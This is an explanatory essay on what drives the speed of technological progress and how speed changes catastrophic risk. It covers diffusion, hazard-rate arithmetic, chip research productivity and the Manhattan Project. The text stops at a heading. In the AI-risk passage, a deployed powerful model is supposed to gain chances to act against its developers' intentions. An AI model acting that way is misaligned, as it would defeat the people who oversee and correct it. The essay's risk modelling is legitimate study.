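# What Sets the Speed of Technological Progress, and How Speed Changes Global Risk

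## What the speed of technological progress is and how it can change catastrophic risk

Technological progress means people can do something they could not do before, or do existing things better or more cheaply. Its speed is how much a stated measure of capability, cost or productivity improves per year. Speeds differ widely between technologies, and the causes include research effort, money, rivalry, demand, regulation, the choices of scientists and, most recently, artificial intelligence that does research.

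Speed also affects global catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that severely harms people across the world. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Faster progress can bring dangerous technologies sooner, but it can also bring protections such as vaccines and detectors sooner, and shorten the time people are exposed to existing dangers. Whether a speed-up helps or harms depends on which technologies it speeds up.

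### Measures of speed

For a whole economy, the usual measure is productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity divides output by a combined index of labour and capital, so it rises only when an economy gets more output from the same workers and equipment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Total Factor Productivity*, put labour productivity growth in American business outside farming at 2.2% for 2025 and total factor productivity growth at 0.8%. Most of the gap came from workers having more equipment, and the rest from a more skilled workforce.

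Neither number measures technology alone. Total factor productivity also reflects economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that output per hour can rise without new technology when firms coming out of a downturn cut surplus hours.

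A narrower approach is to track the price or performance of one technology, such as the cost per watt of a solar panel or the number of calculations a chip performs per second. Engineers can measure both directly, but the figures don't measure how many people use the product or what they gain from it. Another approach is to count the years from a discovery to its use.

These measures can move in opposite directions, as they famously did with computers. Transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors improved and spread from the 1960s onward, yet US productivity growth fell from 2.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.1% afterwards, according to Fortune (2026). The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. One explanation is that firms have to reorganise before new machines raise their productivity. Ozkan,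 a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told Fortune in July 2026 that electrification took several decades to show up in the data because owners first had to rearrange factories and retrain workers.

AI is now repeating the pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe rapid progress in what AI models can do and rapid growth in the number of people and firms using them. They also judge the effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, and attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. AI is therefore moving fast when measured by capability or adoption but slowly when measured by its effect on productivity, so a claim about its speed is unclear unless it specifies the measure. For catastrophic risk, capability is usually the most relevant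 measure, because a weapon can do damage without raising productivity.

### Invention and adoption

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing invention, the first time somebody makes a thing work, with adoption, the process by which people, firms and countries start using it. Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion.

The gap between invention and adoption has historically been long. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended that work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, but it fell from 50 years for the period before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Individual technologies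 vary widely. According to *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, a summary from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), steamships took 117 years to reach global adoption and 4G mobile networks took two. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* attributes this to the internet already being in place.

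First use doesn't show that a technology is widely used, though. A technology can arrive in a country within days and still take many years to change how people there work. Fink and colleagues note that Vietnam took until 1994 to reach the number of personal computers per person that the US had in 1980. Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

The distinction between invention and adoption matters for risk because some dangers need only an invention. If one laboratory makes a pathogen that can cause a pandemic, the danger exists even if nobody else learns the method. Other dangers grow with use, as the harm from burning coal did. Protection usually needs adoption. A vaccine helps once people have taken it, and a software fix helps once administrators have installed it. When invention is fast and adoption is slow, a few people may therefore be able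 to do harm before most people have the defence.

### Hazard, cumulative risk and survival

Comparing a fast path with a slow one requires a way of adding up danger over time. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate added up over a period is the cumulative risk for that period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic analysis of technology and human survival, give the formula that links the two to the chance of coming through:

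probability of survival = e^(−X)

Here X is cumulative risk and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

If the hazard is a constant 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the chance of surviving the century is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%. Cumulative risk can go above 1 because it is not a probability. At the same hazard, it reaches 1 after a thousand years, when the chance of survival is about 37%, and 10 after ten thousand years, when the chance is roughly 1 in 22,000.

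Any constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain if it lasts long enough. But if the hazard falls fast enough, the world may avoid catastrophe forever. For example, if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, successive centuries add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to cumulative risk. That sum never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 82%. More generally, according to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, permanent survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer.

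One estimate puts the existential hazard from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, below one in 870,000 a year. The 0.1% in the example is 870 times that upper bound. If the true hazard is close to 0.1%, almost all of it comes from human activity.

### State risk and transition risk

Speed affects two kinds of risk differently. State risk lasts as long as a technology or condition exists, so the total risk grows with time. Transition risk, which some writers call step risk, comes from developing or introducing a new technology. The entry *State vs. step risk* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

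Asteroids are a state risk because each year that nobody can deflect a large one adds to the chance of a collision. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) mention a frontier virology laboratory in their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*. The danger comes from doing an experiment, and postponing it by ten years does not by itself make it safer.

Under state risk, the chance of catastrophe grows with the time spent in a dangerous stage. If a stage of development has a hazard of 0.5% a year until a reliable defence removes the danger, a society that takes 40 years to pass through it accumulates a hazard of 0.2, which gives about an 18% chance of catastrophe. If the passage takes 20 years, the chance is about 9.5%.

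Pure transition risk gives no such reason to hurry. Five experiments that each have a 1% chance of causing disaster carry the same total risk whether scientists spread them over five years or fifty. Rushing increases the total risk when it makes each experiment more dangerous. That can happen because researchers have learned less before they start, or because several risky projects are harder to control at once than in sequence.

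Advanced AI is one of many technologies that carry both state risk and transition risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The first is a state risk, which accumulates each month because the model has new chances to act against its developers' intentions. The second is a transition risk, which accumulates with each unit of capability gained. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, so on its own it increases state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged.

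*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a related model, starts from a scenario in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is a judgement that other researchers would put much lower or reject, but it is enough to illustrate the trade-off. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39, which the scenario splits equally between state risk and transition risk, at 0.69 each. If development takes twice as long and nobody learns anything extra about safety, state risk doubles to 1.39, transition risk stays at 0.69, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 87.5%.

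People who propose slowing down expect researchers to use the extra time to improve safety. In this example, the added safety knowledge would have to cut the total hazard by a third to get back to 75%, and any larger cut would be a gain. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes the same two effects: slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure at each level of capability. Which effect is larger depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Growth models address a parallel question for technology as a whole. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero.

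### The response window

Extra time helps only if it comes before the harm. The response window is the time between when a danger can be foreseen and when it can cause harm. Whether this window is long enough depends on how long it takes to put protection in place.

Suppose experts foresee a dangerous capability 24 months ahead, and protection against it takes 18 months to prepare. That leaves 6 months to spare. If development doubles in speed but the protective work does not, the danger arrives in month 12, 6 months before the protection is ready. The table includes two further cases. In one, everything doubles in speed. In the other, the protective work consists of 8 months of research, which also doubles in speed, and 10 months of other work, which does not. All the numbers are illustrative.

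| What speeds up | Danger arrives | Protection is ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 24 | Month 18 | 6 months to spare |
| The danger only | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months late |
| The danger and all protective work | Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 months to spare |
| The danger and 8 months of protective work | Month 12 | Month 14 | 2 months late |

If protection still takes 18 months, development only has to go a third faster for the two to arrive together. Even if both go twice as fast, the spare time is cut in half, which leaves less room for a failed trial or a late budget. Six months without protection, at a hazard of 1% a month, adds about a 6% chance of catastrophe. Cryptographers compare timelines in a similar way when they plan the replacement of old encryption.

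The effect of faster technological progress on catastrophic risk depends on which protective work speeds up too. Much of the protective work done in laboratories and on computers does. Better instruments help scientists detect a new disease and design a vaccine against it, and stronger AI models may help researchers test and understand other AI models.

Other work is limited by calendar time. Legislators have to draft a bill, hear objections, find a majority and give people time to comply, and faster computers shorten little of this. A trial meant to show whether a treatment is safe after five years has to run for five years. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval, partly because breeders must adapt them to local soils, climates and pests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper includes an extreme case in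 which safety improves on a fixed timetable and faster technological progress reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero.

However, governments can shorten procedures that take calendar time, either before an emergency or during one. Genetically modified cotton covered 80% of cotton land within about five years in South Africa and roughly ten in the United States, and WIPO attributes the difference partly to streamlined approval in South Africa. The risk is that a shorter procedure may include less checking.

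People can also lengthen the window by noticing the danger earlier. If nobody notices it until it does harm, there is no window, however slowly the technology developed. For dangers that depend on wide use, the window also includes the years of adoption, and average adoption lags have fallen from 50 years to 15, which has removed much of that time.

The same two questions therefore apply to every case that follows, from computer chips to AI research done by AI: what set the pace, and how long was the response window?

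## Computer chips: more researchers working on harder problems

Transistors are the tiny switches that do a computer chip's calculating, and for about half a century the number on a chip has doubled roughly every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmakers Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least another decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. This became known as Moore's law, although it is an observed pattern with no basis in physics.

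Doubling every two years means growing about 41% a year. Economists usually quote the same rate as 35%, because they compound growth continuously. Between 1971 and 2014, this pace multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million.

Planning helped keep the pace steady. A new generation of chips needs new manufacturing machines, materials, design software and test equipment, which come from separate companies but must be ready at about the same time. The semiconductor industry associations of Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Europe and Japan therefore sponsored the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, in which experts set out what the industry would need up to about 15 years ahead. A supplier could look up what its machines had to achieve and by when. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems replaced this roadmap in 2016, with the same 15-year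 horizon.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers from the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patent records to estimate how much of the budget went to semiconductors. They then divided total spending by the average earnings of American men with a university degree. The result is the "effective" number of researchers, or how many the budget could have hired. A company that spends $10 million when a graduate earns $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if it spent half the money on microscopes. Dividing by wages also roughly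 adjusts for talent, since less able recruits tend to earn less.

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. Counting the 1971 workforce as one unit, research productivity fell from 35% per unit in 1971 to about 1.9% (35 ÷ 18) in 2014. It fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If research productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and chip density in 2014 would have been doubling every 40 days.

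The size of the fall depends on which research budgets are included. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 to 26 under narrower and broader definitions of chip research. Using Intel's budget alone would give a factor of 347, but Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues also tried two other wage measures in their 2019 online appendix and got declines of 5.6% and 5.8% a year.

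A more basic objection is that transistor counts leave out much of what chip researchers do, such as reducing energy use. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts this but doubts it can explain the whole decline, because the share of research aimed at density would have to have fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5%.

Bloom and colleagues report that research programmes often treated the doubling as a target. The steady pace may therefore partly reflect companies adding researchers until they could meet the next deadline. Research effort drove progress, but these targets and the demand for better chips helped determine how much effort companies made.

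Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in most of the other fields they studied:

| Field and period | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 23-fold | −9.9% |
| Corn, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 5-fold | −6.2% |
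| Cotton, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | US approvals per year | 9-fold | −3.5% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | −7.2% |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Total factor productivity | 23-fold | −5.1% |

For heart disease, research effort means the number of published clinical trials. Cotton is the exception in the table. Research in some fields got easier before it got harder. In cancer research, for example, each published trial was associated with more years of life saved in the mid-1980s than in 1975. The years of life saved per trial then fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

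Research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of 41. The 23-fold rise in research effort accounts for most of that, and slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded American companies, using sales growth and similar measures as a crude proxy for new ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund repeated the analysis for Germany and China and found a similar decline in Germany and a steeper one in China.

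### The idea production function

Economists describe the link between research and progress with an equation called the idea production function. Let A be the level of technology and S the number of effective researchers. In the simplest version,

growth rate of A = α × S

where α is research productivity. If α is constant, a fixed number of researchers can produce steady percentage growth forever. The record of computer chips contradicts this version, because S rose 18-fold and the growth rate stayed where it was.

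A second version includes the effect of ideas that people have already found:

growth rate of A = α × S ÷ A^β

Multiplying both sides by A gives the amount of new technology per year, α × S × A^(1−β). The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, the two versions are the same. If β is positive, research has diminishing returns, meaning each further percentage improvement takes more work than the last. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount every year, so the percentage growth rate falls as the total grows. If β is above 1, the amount added each year also falls.

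For growth to be steady, the left side of the equation has to be constant, so S has to grow as fast as A^β. Since A^β grows β times as fast as A,

growth rate of A = growth rate of S ÷ β

With diminishing returns, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. A fixed number of researchers keeps improving technology, but by smaller and smaller percentages.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β for chips by dividing the 7% annual fall in research productivity by the 35% annual growth in chip density, which gives 0.2. Their estimate for the US economy is 3.4. This means research productivity fell by about 13% each time chip density doubled, compared with about 90% for each doubling of the whole economy's technology level. Chips therefore had unusually mild diminishing returns. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because density doubled so many times, and companies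 kept paying for more researchers because demand for better chips was growing so fast.

The equation also gives a rough estimate of what the extra researchers achieved. If the chip industry had kept its 1971 workforce, growth in chip density would have slowed from 35% a year to 0.35 ÷ (1 + 0.07 × 43), or about 8.7%, by 2014. Density would have risen about a thousandfold by then, a level that real chips reached around 1991, 23 years earlier.

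One objection is that nobody should have expected a fixed team to produce steady percentage growth. Clancy gives the example of cooks who invent one new recipe a year, which is 10% growth when there are ten recipes and 1% when there are a hundred, even though inventing a recipe is no harder than before. He replies that researchers' tools improve along with the rest of the economy, so growth models do predict that a fixed number of researchers with ever better tools can sustain a constant growth rate. He adds that people have come to expect percentage growth, and that maintaining it has taken more and more effort.

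### Population, education and research funding

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as more people go to university and more graduates go into research. But the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. AI that does research could remove this limit.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) tested the link between population and technology over a million years. He assumed that for most of history technology limited how many people the land could feed, so faster technological progress led to faster population growth. If more people also produce more ideas, large populations should have grown faster than small ones. His tests supported this for most of history.

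The end of the last ice age provided another test, because rising seas cut several regions off from one another about 12,000 years ago. By 1500, according to a passage Athenarium quotes in *The population-technology dynamic*, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang. That order matches the size of the regions. Collins notes in *More people, more ideas* that Kremer also included the still smaller Flinders Island, near Tasmania, where the population eventually died out. But the pattern rests on five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

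The same reasoning implies that a shrinking population would eventually bring progress almost to a halt. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out that women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average (1.8 in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy, according to United Nations figures from 2019). If the population falls by 1% a year forever, all future generations together supply only as much research time as today's population would in 100 years. Even with constant research productivity, incomes in an economy that starts with 1% growth level off at about 2.7 times today's. With a β of 2 to 3, they level off only 60% to 90% above today's. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result. With a constant population, incomes would keep rising without limit, though ever more slowly.

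A slowdown of this kind would take a long time. In Jones's examples with diminishing returns, technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level.

Population growth has also accounted for only a small share of US economic growth so far. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) finds that American growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years because people became better educated, fewer of them worked in jobs that wasted their talents, and a larger share of the world's workforce went into research. The paper's introduction attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones 2014) attributes more than three quarters of growth to education and research intensity. Neither can rise forever, so both papers predict that growth will eventually slow unless something else replaces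 them.

One possible replacement is talent the world currently misses, which Jones calls "finding new Einsteins". A gifted child who never learns mathematics adds nothing to S. Schooling can change that, and so can moving scientists from places without laboratories to places with them, even if the world population doesn't grow. Fernald and Jones thought the rise of China, India and other emerging economies could allow a few more decades of rapid growth in the number of researchers. The number in rich countries, China and Russia together had already grown 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, according to the online appendix by Bloom and colleagues.

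Research funding also works through S. If research productivity were constant, a permanent increase in funding would permanently raise the growth rate. With diminishing returns, the increase speeds up progress for a time and leaves technology at a higher level, but the growth rate eventually returns to where it was. For example, suppose a government had suddenly doubled the number of chip researchers, and the larger workforce had then kept growing at the usual 6.8% a year. Without the doubling, the workforce would have taken about ten years to reach that size, so chips would eventually have been about ten years ahead of schedule. A ten-year lead can matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, even if growth later returns to normal, because everything that depends on the technology can also happen earlier.

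### Have ideas become harder to find?

Recent studies of American companies challenge the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to US Census records covering all private companies with employees. They split the path from research to growth into two steps and measured each.

Fort and colleagues found no decline in the first step, from research to patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. Doubling a company's research budget was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the mid-2010s. They found no decline in the second step, from patents to growth, either. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was strongest in the most recent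 years. The decline was in the growth that patents did not account for. One explanation they suggest is that companies now benefit less from each other's ideas.

These results conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the titles suggest, because the two papers measure different things. Fort and colleagues count patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. With a β of 1, a fixed team could produce the same number of ideas each year while the growth rate fell. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the rest may matter more for growth.

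*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), a study of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, estimates that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s. It attributes weak overall growth to innovations becoming obsolete sooner. When one company's new product replaces a rival's, the company gains more than the economy does. In an early example, the spreadsheet program VisiCalc lost its lead soon after Lotus released a better one in 1983.

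Ando and colleagues also argue that if research productivity were falling by 8% to 10% a year, managers would have noticed and cut their research budgets, but real research spending has grown. This argument is weak because, as the chip industry shows, a company can profit from research that is getting harder if the market for the results grows fast enough.

The new studies weaken the case that research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, where sales and productivity depend on much besides ideas. They barely weaken the case that it has fallen for chips, because a transistor count doesn't depend on sales or market structure. If the obstacle to growth is in markets, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also argues, inventions may be arriving faster than productivity figures suggest. That would matter for risk, because some inventions are dangerous even if they never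 reach a market.

Researchers also disagree about whether new work has become less original. Some measure this with the CD index, which runs from −1 to 1. A paper or patent scores high if later work cites it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it replaced what came before. Average scores have fallen over the decades.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the fall to faulty records. If a database omits a paper's references, it can't show later work citing them, so the paper can get a perfect score by default. The 2024 analysis checked 100 randomly chosen papers and patents listed without references against the original documents, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. In response, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) adjusted statistically for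 records without references and still found a decline. In its results for papers, though, the drop by 1969 is only about 0.01 on the two-point scale, while a missing reference list raises a score by about 0.69. Because such errors are so much larger than the early trend, the index is weak evidence that science has slowed. It also doesn't measure speed, since a field can advance quickly through many improvements that build on one another, as chipmaking did.

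Researchers' careers provide more direct evidence. In 2009 work cited by Bloom and colleagues, the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and that research teams were growing. He argued that as knowledge accumulates, people have to learn more before they can add to it. This "burden of knowledge" is one reason why research might have diminishing returns. Another is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Future speed depends partly on which reason matters more, because better teaching or tools could reduce the burden of knowledge but cannot bring back easy discoveries already made.

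### How much notice chips gave

Few technologies have given as much warning as computer chips. Moore's 1975 forecast implied 15 doublings in 30 years, or about 33,000 times as many transistors on a chip. The industry's roadmaps later gave technical details up to 15 years ahead. The most advanced chip factories were also easy to notice, because only a few companies could afford to build them. The cost of a factory has doubled about every four years and had reached about $14 billion by 2015. The response window for cheap computing itself was therefore several decades long.

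The window could be much shorter for particular uses of cheap computing. The same processors can run a hospital scanner, a computer virus or an AI model, and experts can't tell from a forecast of transistor counts which programs people will write. If a harmful use needed only a known amount of calculation, such as trying every possible key to a code, they could estimate years ahead when it would become affordable. But they couldn't use Moore's law to predict when a use would arrive if it also required a method nobody had invented.

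## The atomic bomb: wartime money and fear of a rival

Unlike chipmakers, who published their plans up to 15 years ahead, governments developed the atomic bomb mostly in secret. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, hit them. Few physicists had expected this. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Speed here means the time from discovery to a usable weapon, which was just over six and a half years for the United States.

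### Discovery and the attempt to keep it secret

Physicists understood the Berlin result within weeks because they already had most of the theory and equipment. James Chadwick had identified the neutron in 1932, and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi began firing neutrons at one element after another in 1934. He split uranium that year without realising it, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a US Department of Energy history. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, both refugees from the Nazis, worked out how much energy the splitting released, and Frisch named it fission. Niels Bohr took the news to the United States in January 1939. By March, teams in Paris and New York had shown that a splitting atom releases new neutrons. If enough of these neutrons split other atoms, they cause a chain reaction.

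Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had also fled the Nazis, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money.

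The discovery of fission strengthened Szilard's case for secrecy. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, that physicists might have to stop publishing and that he might follow up with a cable. No cable came for weeks, so the Paris team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The New York group had the same result. Fermi, who had moved to New York, strongly disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back the group's papers because Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him.

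By early April the plan had wide support. Two prominent British physicists backed it, Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing until the danger had passed. Joliot's team refused. They believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away if it was possible at all, and needed published results to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. An American press report had wrongly suggested that a Washington team had already published the key result.

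That one refusal ended the plan, because laboratories that stayed silent would have lost credit for their results without keeping the secret. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, the paper prompted officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

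A second attempt worked a year later. In 1940 the New York group withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Then in June Gregory Breit, a physicist with a post at the National Academy of Sciences, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results, without any government order. Germany was overrunning France by then, so the danger no longer seemed remote. Breit also had an official position that Szilard lacked, and editors could hold back a paper even if its author saw no risk in it.

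### From $6,000 to $2.2 billion

Government money came slowly at first. According to Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard did most of the early lobbying because their American-born colleagues were so unused to military work. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt that powerful uranium bombs were conceivable and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee in October. Its first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000.

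One reason for the low priority was that most physicists imagined a bomb containing tons of natural uranium. In spring 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee in Britain, estimated the smallest amount of a rare form of uranium that could sustain a chain reaction, known as its critical mass. That amount was small enough that separating it from ordinary uranium looked feasible. A British government committee built on their work and concluded in July 1941 that an existing aircraft could carry a bomb, which might be ready in about two years.

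Two American reviews that spring and summer had not predicted any quick military use. The British report changed officials' minds in Washington because it contained specific plans by scientists they trusted. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US wartime research office, took its findings to Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt approved the project in January 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

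By then 37 of the 80 months between discovery and use had passed. More money could have shortened those 37 months, but only to a limited extent. For example, physicists didn't establish which form of uranium to separate until March 1940.

The bomb project sped up in 1942, when, according to Gosling, it went from having too little money and no deadlines to having plenty of money and too little time. The army took over construction, and in September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the Manhattan Project. Within two days, Groves obtained a higher priority for materials and moved to buy a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had hesitated over.

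Priority mattered as much as money, because the government was rationing materials and labour among thousands of war projects. Manhattan District (1947), the project's internal history, attributes the project's speed largely to its priority ratings. Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, expressed a similar view in *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (Groueff, 1965) and regarded the top rating, AAA, as a turning point. Even so, copper was so scarce that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to make electrical parts.

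The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but so many left that its contractors had hired more than 600,000 by the end of 1946. It cost about $2.2 billion, less than the B-29 bomber, which Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts at roughly $3 billion. Figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* imply that the project took only about 0.6% of American war spending. So a rich country at war could pay for the bomb without giving up much else, although few other countries had the spare industry to try. Britain had the better plan in 1941, but it joined the American project because it couldn't afford its own while fighting for survival.

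### Running several routes at once

A bomb needed either plutonium, an element that reactors produce, or the rare form of uranium. In May 1942 project leaders couldn't tell which of four ways of making either material would work first, so they decided to develop all four. In November they dropped one and took the other three to full-scale plants, skipping the usual smaller trial plants.

*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a study of research management, explains that trying several approaches at once gives managers better information, keeps their options open and protects them against the failure of any one approach. But they also pay for work that may turn out to be unnecessary.

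Suppose a project has two possible routes. Each costs $500 million, takes two years and has a 60% chance of working, whether or not the other works. Managers can start with one route and try the other only if the first fails, or start both immediately.

| Strategy | Success after 2 years | Success after 4 years | Neither works | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 60% | 24% | 16% | $700 million |
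| Both at once | 84% | None | 16% | $1,000 million |

Both strategies have the same overall chance of success, 84%. Running the routes together brings success two years sooner in the 24% of cases where only the second route works. It also costs $300 million more on average, because in 60% of cases the first route would have been enough. That may be a poor bargain for a company with no deadline, but a government that believes an enemy could finish first may be willing to pay far more than $300 million to raise its chance of having a bomb within two years from 60% to 84%.

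The Manhattan Project spent almost half its money on two competing uranium plants, which cost $512 million and $478 million according to Brookings. The first production unit at one plant broke down so badly that Groves shut it in December 1943, and faults that a trial plant might have revealed delayed production by months. The other plant lacked a workable version of a crucial component well into 1944.

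Groves responded by combining the routes. He added a third uranium process, which project leaders had earlier passed over, and fed partly processed material from one plant into another. Processes that each fell short could therefore produce a bomb together, an advantage that the either-or example leaves out. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb, dropped three days later, used plutonium. Either material alone would have given the United States a bomb that summer, but in late 1942 the chemical company DuPont thought the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low.

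### Effects of wartime research funding

Bush's office, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, funded early fission research before the army took over. Its other projects included radar, penicillin and malaria treatments. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected records of more than 2,200 research contracts the office made from 1940 to 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the wartime peak, the federal government funded the research behind almost one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or today.

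Gross and Sampat then followed patenting in clusters, which they define as one technology in one county. Before the war, clusters that would later receive heavy funding had grown at the same rate as the others. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters without funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patenting in 1960 was ten times its pre-war level.

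The growth came as new companies started up or moved in and inventors learned from others nearby. It didn't come mainly from wartime contractors or direct follow-ups to their inventions, and it didn't depend on continued federal money. Because some companies moved in, part of a county's increase could have come at the expense of other places. Gross and Sampat also found that American patenting pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the funded technologies, which suggests a national gain, although the war had also damaged research abroad.

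Five years of emergency funding affected where people invented things, and which technologies they worked on, for at least 25 years. This adds to the model of research funding in the chip industry, in which a temporary increase in researchers has no lasting effect on growth. The funding advanced both weapons and medicine, so the total amount is a poor guide to whether it made the world safer.

### Continuing without a German rival

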